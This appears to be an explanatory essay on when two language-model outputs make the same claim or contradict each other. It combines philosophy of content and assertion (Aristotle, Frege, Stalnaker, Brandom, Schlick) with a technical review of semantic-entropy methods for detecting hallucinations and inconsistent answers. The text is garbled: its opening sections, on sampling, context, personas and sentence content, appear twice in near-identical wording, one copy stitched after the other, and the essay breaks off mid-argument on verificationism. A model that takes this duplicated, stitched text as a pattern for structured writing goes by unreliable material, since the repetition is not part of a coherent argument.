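# When Two Language Model Outputs Say the Same Thing, and When They Contradict Each Other

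## What a model asserts, and when two assertions contradict each other

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it on a very large amount of text, trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and then lets many people use the same trained model at once. Those people often ask it the same thing, in different words and in separate conversations, and the answers do not always agree. One user may read that a dose of medicine is safe while another reads that it is not. The model may have contradicted itself, but a clash of wording is not enough to establish that. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked when two sentences make the same claim, when one claim denies another, and what separates stating something from merely uttering it. Anyone who wants to count a language model's contradictions needs to answer the same questions to know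 what to count.

### Why one question gets many answers

A model works from a context, which includes the user's question and usually also instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier turns of the conversation, and a description of any tools the model can use. Software cuts all this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes how these lists then pass through a stack of processing blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and another layer that adds information to each token's list separately. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where later layers combine the two names and retrieve a stored association with basketball. Attention then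 carries that association to "plays". After the last block, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Random sampling alone can produce conflicting answers. Suppose a model in some context gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. Of ten users with exactly that context, about three will get "No", even though the model and the question are the same for all ten.

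Usually the contexts differ as well, and much of the context affects each new token. For Llama 3 70B, a model far smaller than the leading ones, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links from the first hundred tokens to the prediction at the next position (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions). A rephrased question or a remark many turns back can therefore shift the probabilities. The context also affects the model's persona, the character it writes as. Training makes a helpful assistant the default persona, but the same model can write as a physician or a Shakespearean villain in a suitable context. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same across all these contexts.

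### Sentence, content, assertion and belief

A sentence is a string of words, and its content is the true or false claim a speaker makes with it on a particular occasion. The same sentence can have different contents. If Anna and Bill each say "I am terrified of snakes", Anna's claim is about Anna and Bill's is about Bill. *Propositions and Same-Saying*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, pairs this example with one from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which two different sentences have the same content. A speaker who says "today was fun" has to say "yesterday was fun" to make the same claim the next day.

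## What a model asserts, and when two assertions contradict each other

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A company trains it on a very large amount of writing, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and then lets many people use the same trained model. These people often ask it the same thing in different words and in separate conversations, and the answers do not always agree. One user may read that a dose of medicine is safe while another reads that it is not. The model may have contradicted itself, but conflicting wording is not enough to establish that. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked when two sentences make the same claim, when one claim denies another, and how stating something differs from merely uttering it. Anyone who wants to count a language model's contradictions needs answers to these questions too, in order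 to decide what to count.

### Why one question gets many answers

A model works from a context, which includes the user's question and usually also instructions from the company that runs the service, the earlier turns of the conversation, and a description of any tools the model can use. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of processing blocks, as *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and another layer that adds information to each token's list separately. In "Michael Jordan plays", for example, attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where later layers combine the two names and retrieve a stored association with basketball.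 Attention then carries that association to "plays". After the last block, the model produces a probability for every token that might come next. The program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure until the answer is complete.

Random sampling alone can produce conflicting answers. Suppose that in some context a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. Of ten users with exactly that context, about three will get "No", even though the model and the question are the same for all ten.

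Usually the contexts differ as well, and much of the context affects each new token. For Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 separate links between a hundred earlier tokens and the prediction at token 101 (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions). So a rephrased question or a remark many turns back can shift the probabilities. The context also affects the model's persona, the character in which it writes. Training makes a helpful assistant the default, but in other contexts the same model can write as a physician or a Shakespearean villain. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same in every context.

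### Sentence, content, assertion and belief

A sentence is a string of words. Its content, which philosophers also call a proposition, is what someone says by using the sentence on a particular occasion, and it is what is true or false. If Anna and Bill each say "I am terrified of snakes", they use the same sentence but express different contents, because Anna is talking about herself and Bill about himself. *Propositions and Same-Saying* (2011), the introduction to a collection of papers, pairs this example with a reverse case from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which someone who said "today was fun" has to say "yesterday was fun" a day later to express the same content.

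To assert a content is to put it forward as true, and a speaker can express a content without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." Someone who says this asserts the whole conditional but does not assert that it is raining, even though the words "it is raining" keep their usual content.

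Speakers also convey things they do not assert. If someone is asked where John spends the summer and answers "Somewhere in Canada", they suggest that they do not know where in Canada. If a model gave one user that answer and told another "In Halifax", both assertions could be true. Only the suggestion of ignorance would conflict with the second answer, so a count of contradictory assertions should leave this pair out.

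Belief is an attitude to a content, roughly that of taking it to be true, and a person can believe something without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) mentions a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. A person can also assert something without believing it, as a liar does. Even a sincere assertion does not guarantee belief. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* discusses people who sincerely assert that all races are intellectually equal but are disposed to act as if they were not. He regards these as in-between cases, where it is not quite right to say either that the person has the belief or that they lack it.

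Beliefs also persist when they are not in use. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from judgments active at a given moment. On this account, a neural network's weights would encode its standing attitudes, and its activity during processing would encode the active ones. If that is right, a single output is at best evidence about a standing belief, just as one remark is evidence about a person's views.

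### Quasi-belief

It is disputed whether language models have beliefs, but many questions about their outputs do not depend on the answer. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-belief" to set the dispute aside. A system quasi-believes something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Some philosophers hold that real belief is nothing more than this. Chalmers adopts their definition for quasi-belief without assuming that they are right about real belief. If we say that a model quasi-believes that Paris is the capital of France, we predict, among other things, that it will answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, correct a user who writes "Lyon", and book a train to Paris when asked to plan a visit to the French ministries.

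Chalmers argues that a consistent core of behaviour is enough to ground many quasi-beliefs, even if the model is erratic elsewhere. In domains where its behaviour is too inconsistent, the model lacks quasi-beliefs. So if a model's answers to some question split evenly between yes and no, it may have no quasi-belief on the matter, rather than two opposed ones. There is some evidence for a consistent core. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and tested whether it helped to predict responses to new prompts. They found belief a useful description for highly capable models.

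### Four conditions for a self-contradiction

A speaker has contradicted itself only if all of the following hold:

1. *Denial.* The second content denies the first.
2. *Assertion.* Both contents were put forward as true.
3. *Single speaker.* One speaker asserted both.
4. *No change of mind.* The speaker did not revise its view in between.

*On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle's study of arguments that only seem to refute an opponent, already contains most of what the denial condition requires. Aristotle says a real refutation must contradict the thing and not merely the name, and must do so in "the same respect and relation and manner and time". Two is double one but not double three, so "two is double" and "two is not double" can both be true if the first means double one and the second means double three. Similarly, an object can be double another in length but not in breadth.

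The word "not" does not always signal a denial. Someone who says "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" is objecting to the word "car" and still believes that Volkswagens are cars. Two claims can also exclude each other when neither contains "not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Contradiction* (2006) separates contradictories, of which exactly one is true, from contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. "The dog is black" and "the dog is white" are contraries, since both are false if the dog is brown. Each contrary entails the denial of the other, so a speaker who asserts both is one short inference away from asserting a content and its denial. It seems reasonable to count such pairs as contradictions, provided the inference really is short.

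The assertion condition excludes outputs in which a claim is only recited, supposed or acted out. The single-speaker condition is harder to apply to a model than to a person. Candidates for the speaker include the model itself, the instance (the model as it runs through one conversation) and the persona. Chat windows look like the apps people use to message friends, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, warns that this resemblance encourages a mistaken picture of one coherent person at the other end.

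Aristotle's "same time" is the time a claim is about, whereas a change of mind concerns the time at which someone speaks. "The shop is open", said at noon, is compatible with "the shop is not open", said at midnight, and neither revises the other. If a user points out an arithmetic mistake and the model then gives a different total, the two totals conflict, but the second replaces the first. This kind of change is easy enough to recognise within one conversation. It is much less clear what a change of mind across conversations could be, since the weights stay fixed and the second conversation may contain no trace of the first.

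### Five pairs of outputs

The following pairs are invented. In each, both outputs come from one model.

| Pair | One output | The other output | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | "It's Paris." | "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." | Two answers to one question |
| Twain | "Mark Twain was born in Missouri." | "Samuel Clemens was not born in Missouri." | Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens |
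| Dose | "Yes, that dose is safe." | "No, that dose is not safe." | Said to two users |
| Browsing | "I can browse the web." | "I cannot browse the web." | Two deployments of the model |
| Aristotle | "The Earth orbits the Sun." | "The Earth does not move." | The second said while playing Aristotle |

The capital pair looks like plain agreement, but it belongs here because the denial condition requires a way to tell when two outputs have the same content. A later "No, it isn't Paris" denies both answers only if both say the same thing. The first answer depends on the question for its subject, and the second adds "indeed", which may or may not contribute to its content.

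It is also unclear whether the Twain pair meets the denial condition, because of the names. Both names refer to the same person, so the sentences cannot both be true. But a reader who did not know that could accept both without making a logical error.

In the dose pair, two conditions are in doubt: that one answer denies the other, and that both come from a single speaker. "That dose" refers to whatever each user described, perhaps different drugs or different patients. Even if the details match exactly, the answers come from separate conversations with no visible revision between them, so the change-of-mind condition is hard to apply. The same two conditions are in doubt in the browsing pair, because one deployment may include a search tool that the other lacks, and "I" may not refer to the same thing in both. In the Aristotle pair, the main doubt is whether the outputs are assertions, and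 a secondary one is whether the persona counts as a speaker in its own right.

### Criteria of identity, and why grain matters

The denial condition needs a criterion of identity for contents, a rule that fixes when content A and content B are one and the same. Geometry offers a simple model. Williamson (1998), in *Identity*, observes that knowing what directions are involves knowing that parallel lines have identical directions. This suggests a rule:

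the direction of line *a* = the direction of line *b* if and only if *a* and *b* are parallel.

A criterion for contents would have the same shape:

the content of sentence *S* in context *c* = the content of sentence *T* in context *d* if and only if *S* in *c* stands in relation *R* to *T* in *d*.

The dispute is over what *R* should be. Some philosophers, following the slogan "no entity without identity", would refuse to talk about contents at all until someone specifies *R*.

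Identity imposes two constraints, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Identity*. First, the relation must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so if *S* says what *T* says, and *T* says what *U* says, then *S* says what *U* says. Second, identical things share all their properties, so if something is true of one content and false of another, the two contents are different. Many philosophers apply this second constraint to names. They argue that someone could believe that Samuel Clemens had a moustache without believing that Mark Twain had one, so these are different contents even though they are true in exactly the same possible situations. Their opponents reply that such a person does believe both, and that only the choice of words makes it sound wrong to say so.

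Proposals for *R* differ in grain, or how finely they divide contents. *Propositions and Same-Saying* lists a range. At the coarse end, all sentences with the same truth value share a content, so there are only two contents, and every falsehood denies every truth. A model that got a single date wrong would then have contradicted every correct statement it ever made.

A less drastic rule counts two sentences as saying the same thing when they are necessarily equivalent, meaning true in exactly the same possible situations. This rule still treats many different claims as the same. As Bjerring and Schwarz point out in *Granularity problems*, "2+2=4" and "there are infinitely many primes" are both true in every possible situation, so the rule gives them the same content. A model that asserted the first and denied the second would contradict itself under this rule, though it seems to have made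 an ordinary mistake about primes.

On the finest criterion, no two distinct sentences have the same content. Suppose a model tells one user "That dose is safe" and tells another, with every relevant detail the same, "Taking that amount would be dangerous". On this criterion the two contents are unrelated, and there is no reason to treat one as ruling out the other. Any contradiction could go unnoticed if the model happened to reword it.

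The right grain presumably lies somewhere in between, but Bjerring and Schwarz argue that any notion of content there will be implausibly coarse, implausibly fine, or both. Part of the difficulty is that sameness of content is transitive. If a trivial logical step, such as removing a double negation or swapping the two halves of an "and", never changes the content, then neither does a chain of such steps. In propositional logic, these chains connect any two logically equivalent sentences, even when the equivalence is far from obvious. A rule meant to allow only small differences therefore gives the same content to sentences that differ greatly. Avoiding this result requires some trivial step to change the content, and it is hard to see which.

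One option is to use different criteria of sameness for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a job applicant who hears of either a 40% chance of succeeding or a 60% chance of failing. The two descriptions are necessarily equivalent, but people are readier to believe in a good outcome when they hear the first. We might use a coarse criterion for what the descriptions say and a finer one for what people come to believe on hearing them. *Propositions and Same-Saying* mentions this approach among the possible replies to the puzzle about names. If we applied it to language models, two outputs could contradict each other as assertions even if the quasi-beliefs behind them, which we would distinguish more finely, did not.

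## Same entailments: the test of mutual entailment and its automated versions

One sentence entails another if the first cannot be true unless the second is also true. "Paris is the capital of France" entails "France has a capital", but the reverse fails because the capital could have been Lyon. Under the criterion of mutual entailment, two sentences have the same content if and only if each entails the other. This is one of the coarser criteria for sameness of content. Engineers like it because a program can apply it, at least roughly, to thousands of answers, and many tools for measuring the consistency of a language model's answers are based on it.

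### Possible worlds and inferential roles

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies the content of a sentence with the set of worlds in which it is true. Logical relations between contents then become relations between sets, as *Propositions and Same-Saying* explains. Content A entails B when A is a subset of B, and the two are incompatible when no world belongs to both. If A and B entail each other, each is a subset of the other, so they are the same set and, on this view, the same content.

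It also gives clear results for contradiction. The sets for contraries such as "the dog is black" and "the dog is white" do not overlap. In the Twain pair, if both names pick out the same man in every world, the two outputs are never true in the same world, so they contradict each other even if the reader has never heard of the pen name.

Robert Brandom, another philosopher, instead holds an inferentialist view, on which the content of a claim depends on its role in reasoning, meaning what it commits a speaker to and what it rules out. Someone who says that Paris is the capital of France is committed to France having a capital, and cannot add that the capital is Lyon without taking something back. Two claims have the same content if they bring the same commitments and rule out the same things.

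Frege had a similar idea in the nineteenth century. He held that two judgments share their "conceptual content" when the same conclusions follow from each, whatever further judgments we combine them with. Sbardolini, in *Semantic Abstractionism*, turns this into an explicit rule:

the content of *A* = the content of *B* if and only if, for every set of premises Γ and every conclusion *C*, Γ and *A* together entail *C* exactly when Γ and *B* together entail *C*.

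On the usual assumptions about entailment, this rule agrees with mutual entailment, even though it covers every possible set of extra premises Γ. Suppose *A* and *B* have the same consequences. *B* entails itself, so *A* must entail *B*, and by the same reasoning *B* entails *A*. Conversely, suppose *A* and *B* entail each other. Anything that follows from Γ and *B* also follows from Γ and *A*, because *B* itself follows from *A*, and the same holds in the other direction. So the possible-worlds version and the inferentialist version can differ only if "entails" has a different meaning in each.

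### Believing one theorem and believing them all

The main objection to the possible-worlds version is that it gives all necessary truths, such as "2+2=4" and the infinity of primes, the same content, so anyone who believes one of them would believe them all. But as Sbardolini points out, a rational person could apparently believe that triangles have 3 sides without believing that 1021 is prime.

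The problem applies even to people who have never thought about mathematics. "Paris is the capital of France and 1021 is prime" is true in exactly the worlds where Paris is the capital of France. It therefore has the same content as its first half, so anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France believes the whole conjunction. If believing a conjunction involves believing both parts, then everyone who believes anything believes every theorem.

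Mathematical mistakes also cause trouble. A necessary falsehood such as "7 × 8 = 54" is true in no world, so its content is the empty set, which is a subset of every set and shares no world with any of them. A model that makes this mistake asserts something that entails everything and is incompatible with all its other outputs, even unrelated ones such as a statement about the capital of France.

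Stalnaker accepts coarse-grained contents and looks for another explanation of why mathematics seems informative. Stalnaker (1990) concedes some points to those who tie thought closely to language, but maintains that coarse contents are enough to explain how thought and language are related. Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, summarises his view as the claim that mathematical information is information about mathematical sentences and expressions. A student who learns that 1021 is prime learns that the sentence "1021 is prime" expresses a truth. People could have used those words and numerals differently, in which case the sentence might not have expressed a truth, so the student has ruled out some possibilities.

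Stalnaker's *Assertion Revisited* treats identity statements similarly. O'Leary does not know that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are names for Venus). For all he knows, people use "Hesperus" for a body that appears in the evening and "Phosphorus" for a different one that appears in the morning. If that were so, the sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be false. Telling him that Hesperus is Phosphorus lets him rule out such possibilities, even though the sentence as we actually use it expresses a necessary truth.

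Nuffer argues that this reply fails because of a variant of an objection from the logician Alonzo Church. Roughly, a mathematician who speaks only German can believe that 1021 is prime without having any opinion about an English sentence. If the belief were about the English words, she could not have it. Nuffer concludes that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid this objection fails.

Another defence, which Sbardolini mentions, divides a person's beliefs into fragments that the person does not always combine. This could explain why someone fails to draw a conclusion from premises held in different fragments, but it doesn't seem to explain how someone could fail to believe a theorem. A theorem is true in every possible world, so if each fragment is a set of worlds, the person already believes the theorem in every fragment.

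Sbardolini's own solution is to narrow the notion of entailment. On his account, an entailment must preserve truth in every possible world, but it also depends on which inferences competent speakers accept, which linguists can test experimentally. "3 is greater than 2" and "2 is smaller than 3" still have the same content, but "1021 is prime" no longer entails "triangles have 3 sides". An inferentialist can also distinguish the last two claims, because claiming that 1021 is prime commits a speaker to denying that seven children could share 1021 marbles equally, and claiming that triangles have 3 sides does not.

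It is less clear that the narrower notion can remain transitive. If it is transitive and includes every obvious step, Bjerring and Schwarz's chains of trivial steps will bring back entailments that are far from obvious. If it is not transitive, mutual entailment may not be an equivalence relation, and the argument that it agrees with Sbardolini's rule no longer works.

This doesn't matter much for questions about capitals, launch dates or doses of medicine, because the answers are contingent and mutual entailment in the possible-worlds sense separates them well enough. It is no use for grading a model's mathematics, which needs a finer criterion, perhaps one based on what makes each theorem true.

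### Semantic entropy

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) made mutual entailment a practical tool for studying language models by using it to measure how uncertain a model is about an answer. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one output and high when it spreads the probability widely. But a model may split its probability between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital", which raises the entropy even though the model is not uncertain about the capital.

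In one of their examples, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. If we treat these as three different answers, their entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the same as for "Paris", "Rome" and "London" with those probabilities. If we first add the probabilities of the two Paris answers, the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues called this second measure semantic entropy.

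A year later, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, applied the method to what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with the random draw. For example, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the correct protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes named an incorrect one.

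The procedure has four steps:

1. *Sample.* Ask the model the same question several times, typically ten.
2. *Test entailment.* Take two answers and use a second program to classify whether the first, read together with the question, entails the second. Then swap them and repeat.
3. *Cluster.* Put an answer into an existing cluster if it and the first member of that cluster entail each other. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
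4. *Compute the entropy.* If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in cluster *k*, the semantic entropy is *H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

For the second step, Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Farquhar and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5, a general language model, for the same three labels in most of their experiments. The formula in the fourth step is the discrete version, used when the probabilities of the answers are unavailable. The full version weights each answer by its probability, and the two versions performed about equally well.

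Suppose we ask a model for the capital of France ten times, and six answers say Paris, three say Lyon and one says Marseille. Then

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they were all different. Suppose that three of the Paris answers are short and three are long, and the classifier does not recognise them as equivalent. The clusters then have three, three, three and one members, and the entropy rises to 3 × 0.36 + 0.23 ≈ 1.31 nats, although the answers still make the same claims about the capital. If a perfectly consistent model answered "Paris" ten times, five times briefly and five times at length, the same mistake would raise its entropy from 0 to 0.69, the same value as if it had named two different cities five times each.

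Taking only ten samples tends to shift the figure the other way. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete version underestimates entropy at ordinary sample sizes because some of the meanings a model could produce never appear. One correction they consider, taken from ecologists' estimates of unseen species, multiplies the number of clusters by *n*/(*n* − *f*), where *n* is the number of answers and *f* is the number of clusters with a single member. In the first example this gives 3 × 10/9 ≈ 3.3, so there may be a fourth answer we have not seen.

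Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment test against 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets, and it was right about 93% of the time on one and 95% on the other. Accuracy fell to 61% on the garbled answers that a model produces when sampling is made much more random. Farquhar and colleagues then tried semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one, a statistic known as AUROC, for which guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79 and ordinary entropy 0.69.

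A model that answers "Lyon" ten times gets the lowest possible score, a semantic entropy of zero, even if Lyon is wrong. A high score can come from answers that are compatible with each other. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The date entails the year but the year does not entail the date, so the program put the answers in two clusters and treated the model as uncertain. The two answers do differ in content, but they are compatible, so a count of contradictions should exclude them.

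### Why clustering needs a transitive relation

Liu (2025) explains in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* that a program needs an equivalence relation to sort answers into clusters that do not overlap. The relation must therefore be transitive, as sameness of content is. Entailment in the possible-worlds sense is guaranteed to be transitive, but a classifier's results are not, because it classifies each pair separately and nothing keeps the results consistent with one another.

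The clustering step compares a new answer only with the first member of each cluster. This is safe if the classifier's verdicts are transitive, but if they are not, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers. For example, a classifier might judge "The capital is Paris" equivalent to both "Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", but not judge those two equivalent to each other. If the answers arrive from shortest to longest, the second joins the first, but the third does not match "Paris" and starts its own cluster, so the entropy is 0.64. If "The capital is Paris" arrives first, both of the others join it and the entropy is 0. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order might affect their clusters, but they looked through the outputs and concluded that this was not a noticeable problem in practice.

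It is hard to say how often machine verdicts break transitivity, because the nearest evidence is about preferences. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used four language models to judge machine-written summaries. Violations were rare overall, but between 33% and 50% of the documents had at least one cycle, in which a judge preferred one summary to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. On the worst document, 30% of the triples of summaries formed cycles. Quality may well be harder to judge consistently than sameness of meaning, so I would not apply these rates to semantic entropy.

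Researchers have tried several fixes. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, links any two answers that entail each other, then puts all answers connected by a chain of links into one cluster. This forces the relation to be transitive, but one mistaken link can merge two large clusters. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) also adds a claim to a cluster if it matches any one member, but then splits the larger clusters.

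Liu treats the verdicts as noisy, assuming that the classifier links two equivalent answers with one fixed probability and two non-equivalent answers with another. Liu proves that, under this assumption, the entropy estimated using a standard technique for finding groups in networks approaches the true value as the number of answers grows. The proof depends on the errors being random. If a classifier regularly rejects pairs of one short and one long answer, collecting more answers will only make the false split seem better supported.

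Sometimes the problem lies in the relation rather than the classifier. For short claims taken from biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which counts two answers as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This test would match "1998" with "1 October 1998", as most people would want. But it would also match "1998" with "3 March 1998", and the two full dates contradict each other. Even a perfect classifier therefore could not use this relation to sort the three answers into consistent clusters.

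### Short answers, long answers and changed facts

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the weak point of these methods is how they compare two answers, and that researchers have worked mostly on the calculation that comes afterward. They tested three common ways to compare answers. One uses an entailment classifier. The other two turn each answer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and measure how closely the vectors point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. One of these gets its vectors from a general-purpose sentence encoder, and the other gets them from the language model's internal activity.

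For the entailment classifier, they sampled 20 answers to each question, kept the correct ones, and paired the shortest with the longest. For the sentence encoder, they took a correct answer and had a language model replace the key fact with a false one and leave the rest of the wording unchanged. For the internal vectors, they looked for a correct and an incorrect answer that ended in the same four words, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". The last column of the table gives the scores of an encoder they trained themselves.

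| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Existing method | Its mean score | New encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct answers | 1,000 | Entailment classifier | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Correct answer and the same answer with the key fact changed | 1,000 | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Correct and incorrect answers with the same ending | 491 | Internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.35 |

The existing methods thus gave low scores to answers that agree and high scores to answers that conflict. The first score is a probability and the others are similarities, so they are not on a common scale, but each is far from what a test of sameness should produce.

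Hoche and colleagues explain the 0.29 by saying that the shorter answer does not entail the extra detail in the longer one. This can explain only part of the low score. The score averages the two directions, so it would have been at least about 0.5 if the longer answers had reliably entailed the shorter ones. An average of 0.29 means that the classifier's mean probability for entailment from longer to shorter was no higher than 0.58. The classifier may have trouble with answers that are not full sentences. When Hoche and colleagues compared complete sentences with bare reference answers such as "Paris", it scored only 0.27.

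Their new encoder reads the question together with one answer and produces a vector for the pair. To train it, they sampled ten answers to each of 3,160 questions from a small language model, and a larger model marked each answer right or wrong against a reference. Each training example consists of two correct answers, *a* and *b*, and an incorrect answer *w* to the same question. Training reduces the loss

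max(0, sim(*a*, *w*) − sim(*a*, *b*) + 0.2),

which reaches zero once the two correct answers are more similar to each other than *a* is to *w* by at least 0.2. Because *w* answers the same question, often in much the same words, the encoder has to pick up on the fact that differs.

Hoche and colleagues put the encoder into seven existing measures of uncertainty and tested each on 18 combinations of models and datasets. Performance improved in 120 of the 126 cases. For semantic entropy, the mean AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.73, and the best of the new variants reached 0.76. The comparisons also ran about 30 times faster, because the encoder processes each answer once instead of once per pair. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input had a small but consistent effect, lowering the best variant's score from 0.759 to 0.742. The choice of wrong answers for training mattered more, and using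 answers to unrelated questions gave only 0.705.

These are gains in spotting wrong answers, which is not quite the same as telling whether two answers agree. An encoder trained on correct answers might learn to group only those. Hoche and colleagues say that it groups wrong answers too, and report a similarity of 0.98 for two ways of saying that the capital of France is Madrid. That is encouraging, but it is one pair. The clustering also puts two answers together when their similarity exceeds 0.5, and answers with a changed fact average 0.45, so presumably a fair number of contradictory pairs still end up in the same cluster.

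### Whether all correct answers are equivalent

The training method assumes that all correct answers to a question have the same meaning. This is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name three cities in Europe", an example from *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026). One output might list Paris, Rome and Oslo, and another Madrid, Vienna and Prague. Both are correct and they do not conflict, but neither entails the other. Yotkova and colleagues sort answers into eight classes and put answers like these in the class "alternative-correct", separate from answers equivalent to the reference.

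Questions with several correct answers are common. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes underspecified questions, such as "Which continent is the most diverse?", from clear requests that many outputs could satisfy, such as "Write a poem about AI". McCabe and colleagues built a test set of 131 questions, some with hundreds of acceptable answers. A model that gives varied correct answers can look uncertain when it is not. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) describes an entropy-based measure that rated a question about types of skiing at the 2018 Winter Olympics as difficult, although every model tested answered it correctly.

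Testing entailment against a single reference answer can give a low score to a correct answer that differs from the reference. Yotkova and colleagues' scoring method rewrites each answer as a full statement, to handle fragments like "Paris", and then checks entailment in both directions. It gives 1 for entailment and 0.3 for neutral. Even with a perfect classifier, a correct list of three cities different from those in the reference would be neutral in both directions and score 0.3, although their classification gives such an answer the top rank.

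The assumption can also fail when a question has only one correct answer. Hoche and colleagues illustrate their short and long pairs with the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The short answer is "Charles Darwin." The long one also gives the year he published the book, 1859. They describe such pairs as equivalent by construction, but a third output that gave the year as 1860 would contradict only the long answer.

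The two Darwin outputs give the same answer to the question. We can think of a question as dividing possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. Darwin wrote the book in one group of worlds, Wallace wrote it in another, and so on. Two outputs give the same answer if they select the same group, even if their content otherwise differs. Hoche and colleagues' encoder is meant to capture this relation, which is coarser than sameness of content.

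The coarser relation is often the one we want for counting contradictions. Its groups do not overlap, so two outputs that select different groups cannot both be true. For example, "Darwin" and "Wallace" are contraries when each names the sole author. We cannot count contradictions this way when outputs leave several groups open, as "1998" does, or when the question asks for examples. Different answers may not conflict in those cases, so we have to check directly whether both could be true.

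### The capital pair

As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", the first output in the capital pair, "It's Paris", means that the capital of France is Paris.

The second, "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", adds two words that might matter. "City" makes no difference, since someone who asks for a country's capital is asking for its capital city. "Indeed" suggests that the speaker is confirming something already said or expected. If nobody had mentioned Paris, the word would be out of place, but the sentence would still be true. The output conveys this suggestion without asserting it, like the hint of ignorance in "Somewhere in Canada".

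So each output entails the other, and unlike the longer Darwin answer, neither makes an additional claim. They are true in the same possible worlds and commit a speaker to the same things about France. By the test of mutual entailment, they have the same content, and a later output that answers the same question with "No, it isn't Paris" contradicts both.

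## Same verification: what would settle whether it is true

Another criterion, besides mutual entailment, comes from the philosophical view called verificationism. Two sentences have the same content under this criterion if and only if the same evidence or procedure would establish both. Programs that check long answers from language models use a version of this criterion by breaking an answer into claims and looking for evidence for each one.

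### The logical positivists

Moritz Schlick belonged to the Vienna Circle, the group of philosophers and scientists who developed logical positivism in the 1920s and 1930s. He wrote in *Meaning and verification* that "the meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification". His model was Einstein, who explained what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time by describing an experiment that would show whether they did.

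Schlick also used the idea to judge whether two sentences have the same content. If you felt pain whenever a friend's body was injured, you might say "I can feel somebody else's pain", or you might insist that any pain you feel is yours and say "I can feel pain in other bodies". The same circumstances would verify both sentences, so Schlick counted them as one proposition expressed in two languages.

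Ayer (1952), in *Language, Truth, and Logic*, required only that a claim be verifiable in principle. Nobody could then look at the far side of the Moon, but Ayer knew what observations would show whether it had mountains. He also required only that evidence make a claim probable, since no finite series of observations could prove a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous".

If evidence comes in degrees, a natural way to state the criterion is that *A* and *B* have the same content if and only if

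P(*A* | *E*) = P(*B* | *E*) for every possible body of observations *E*.

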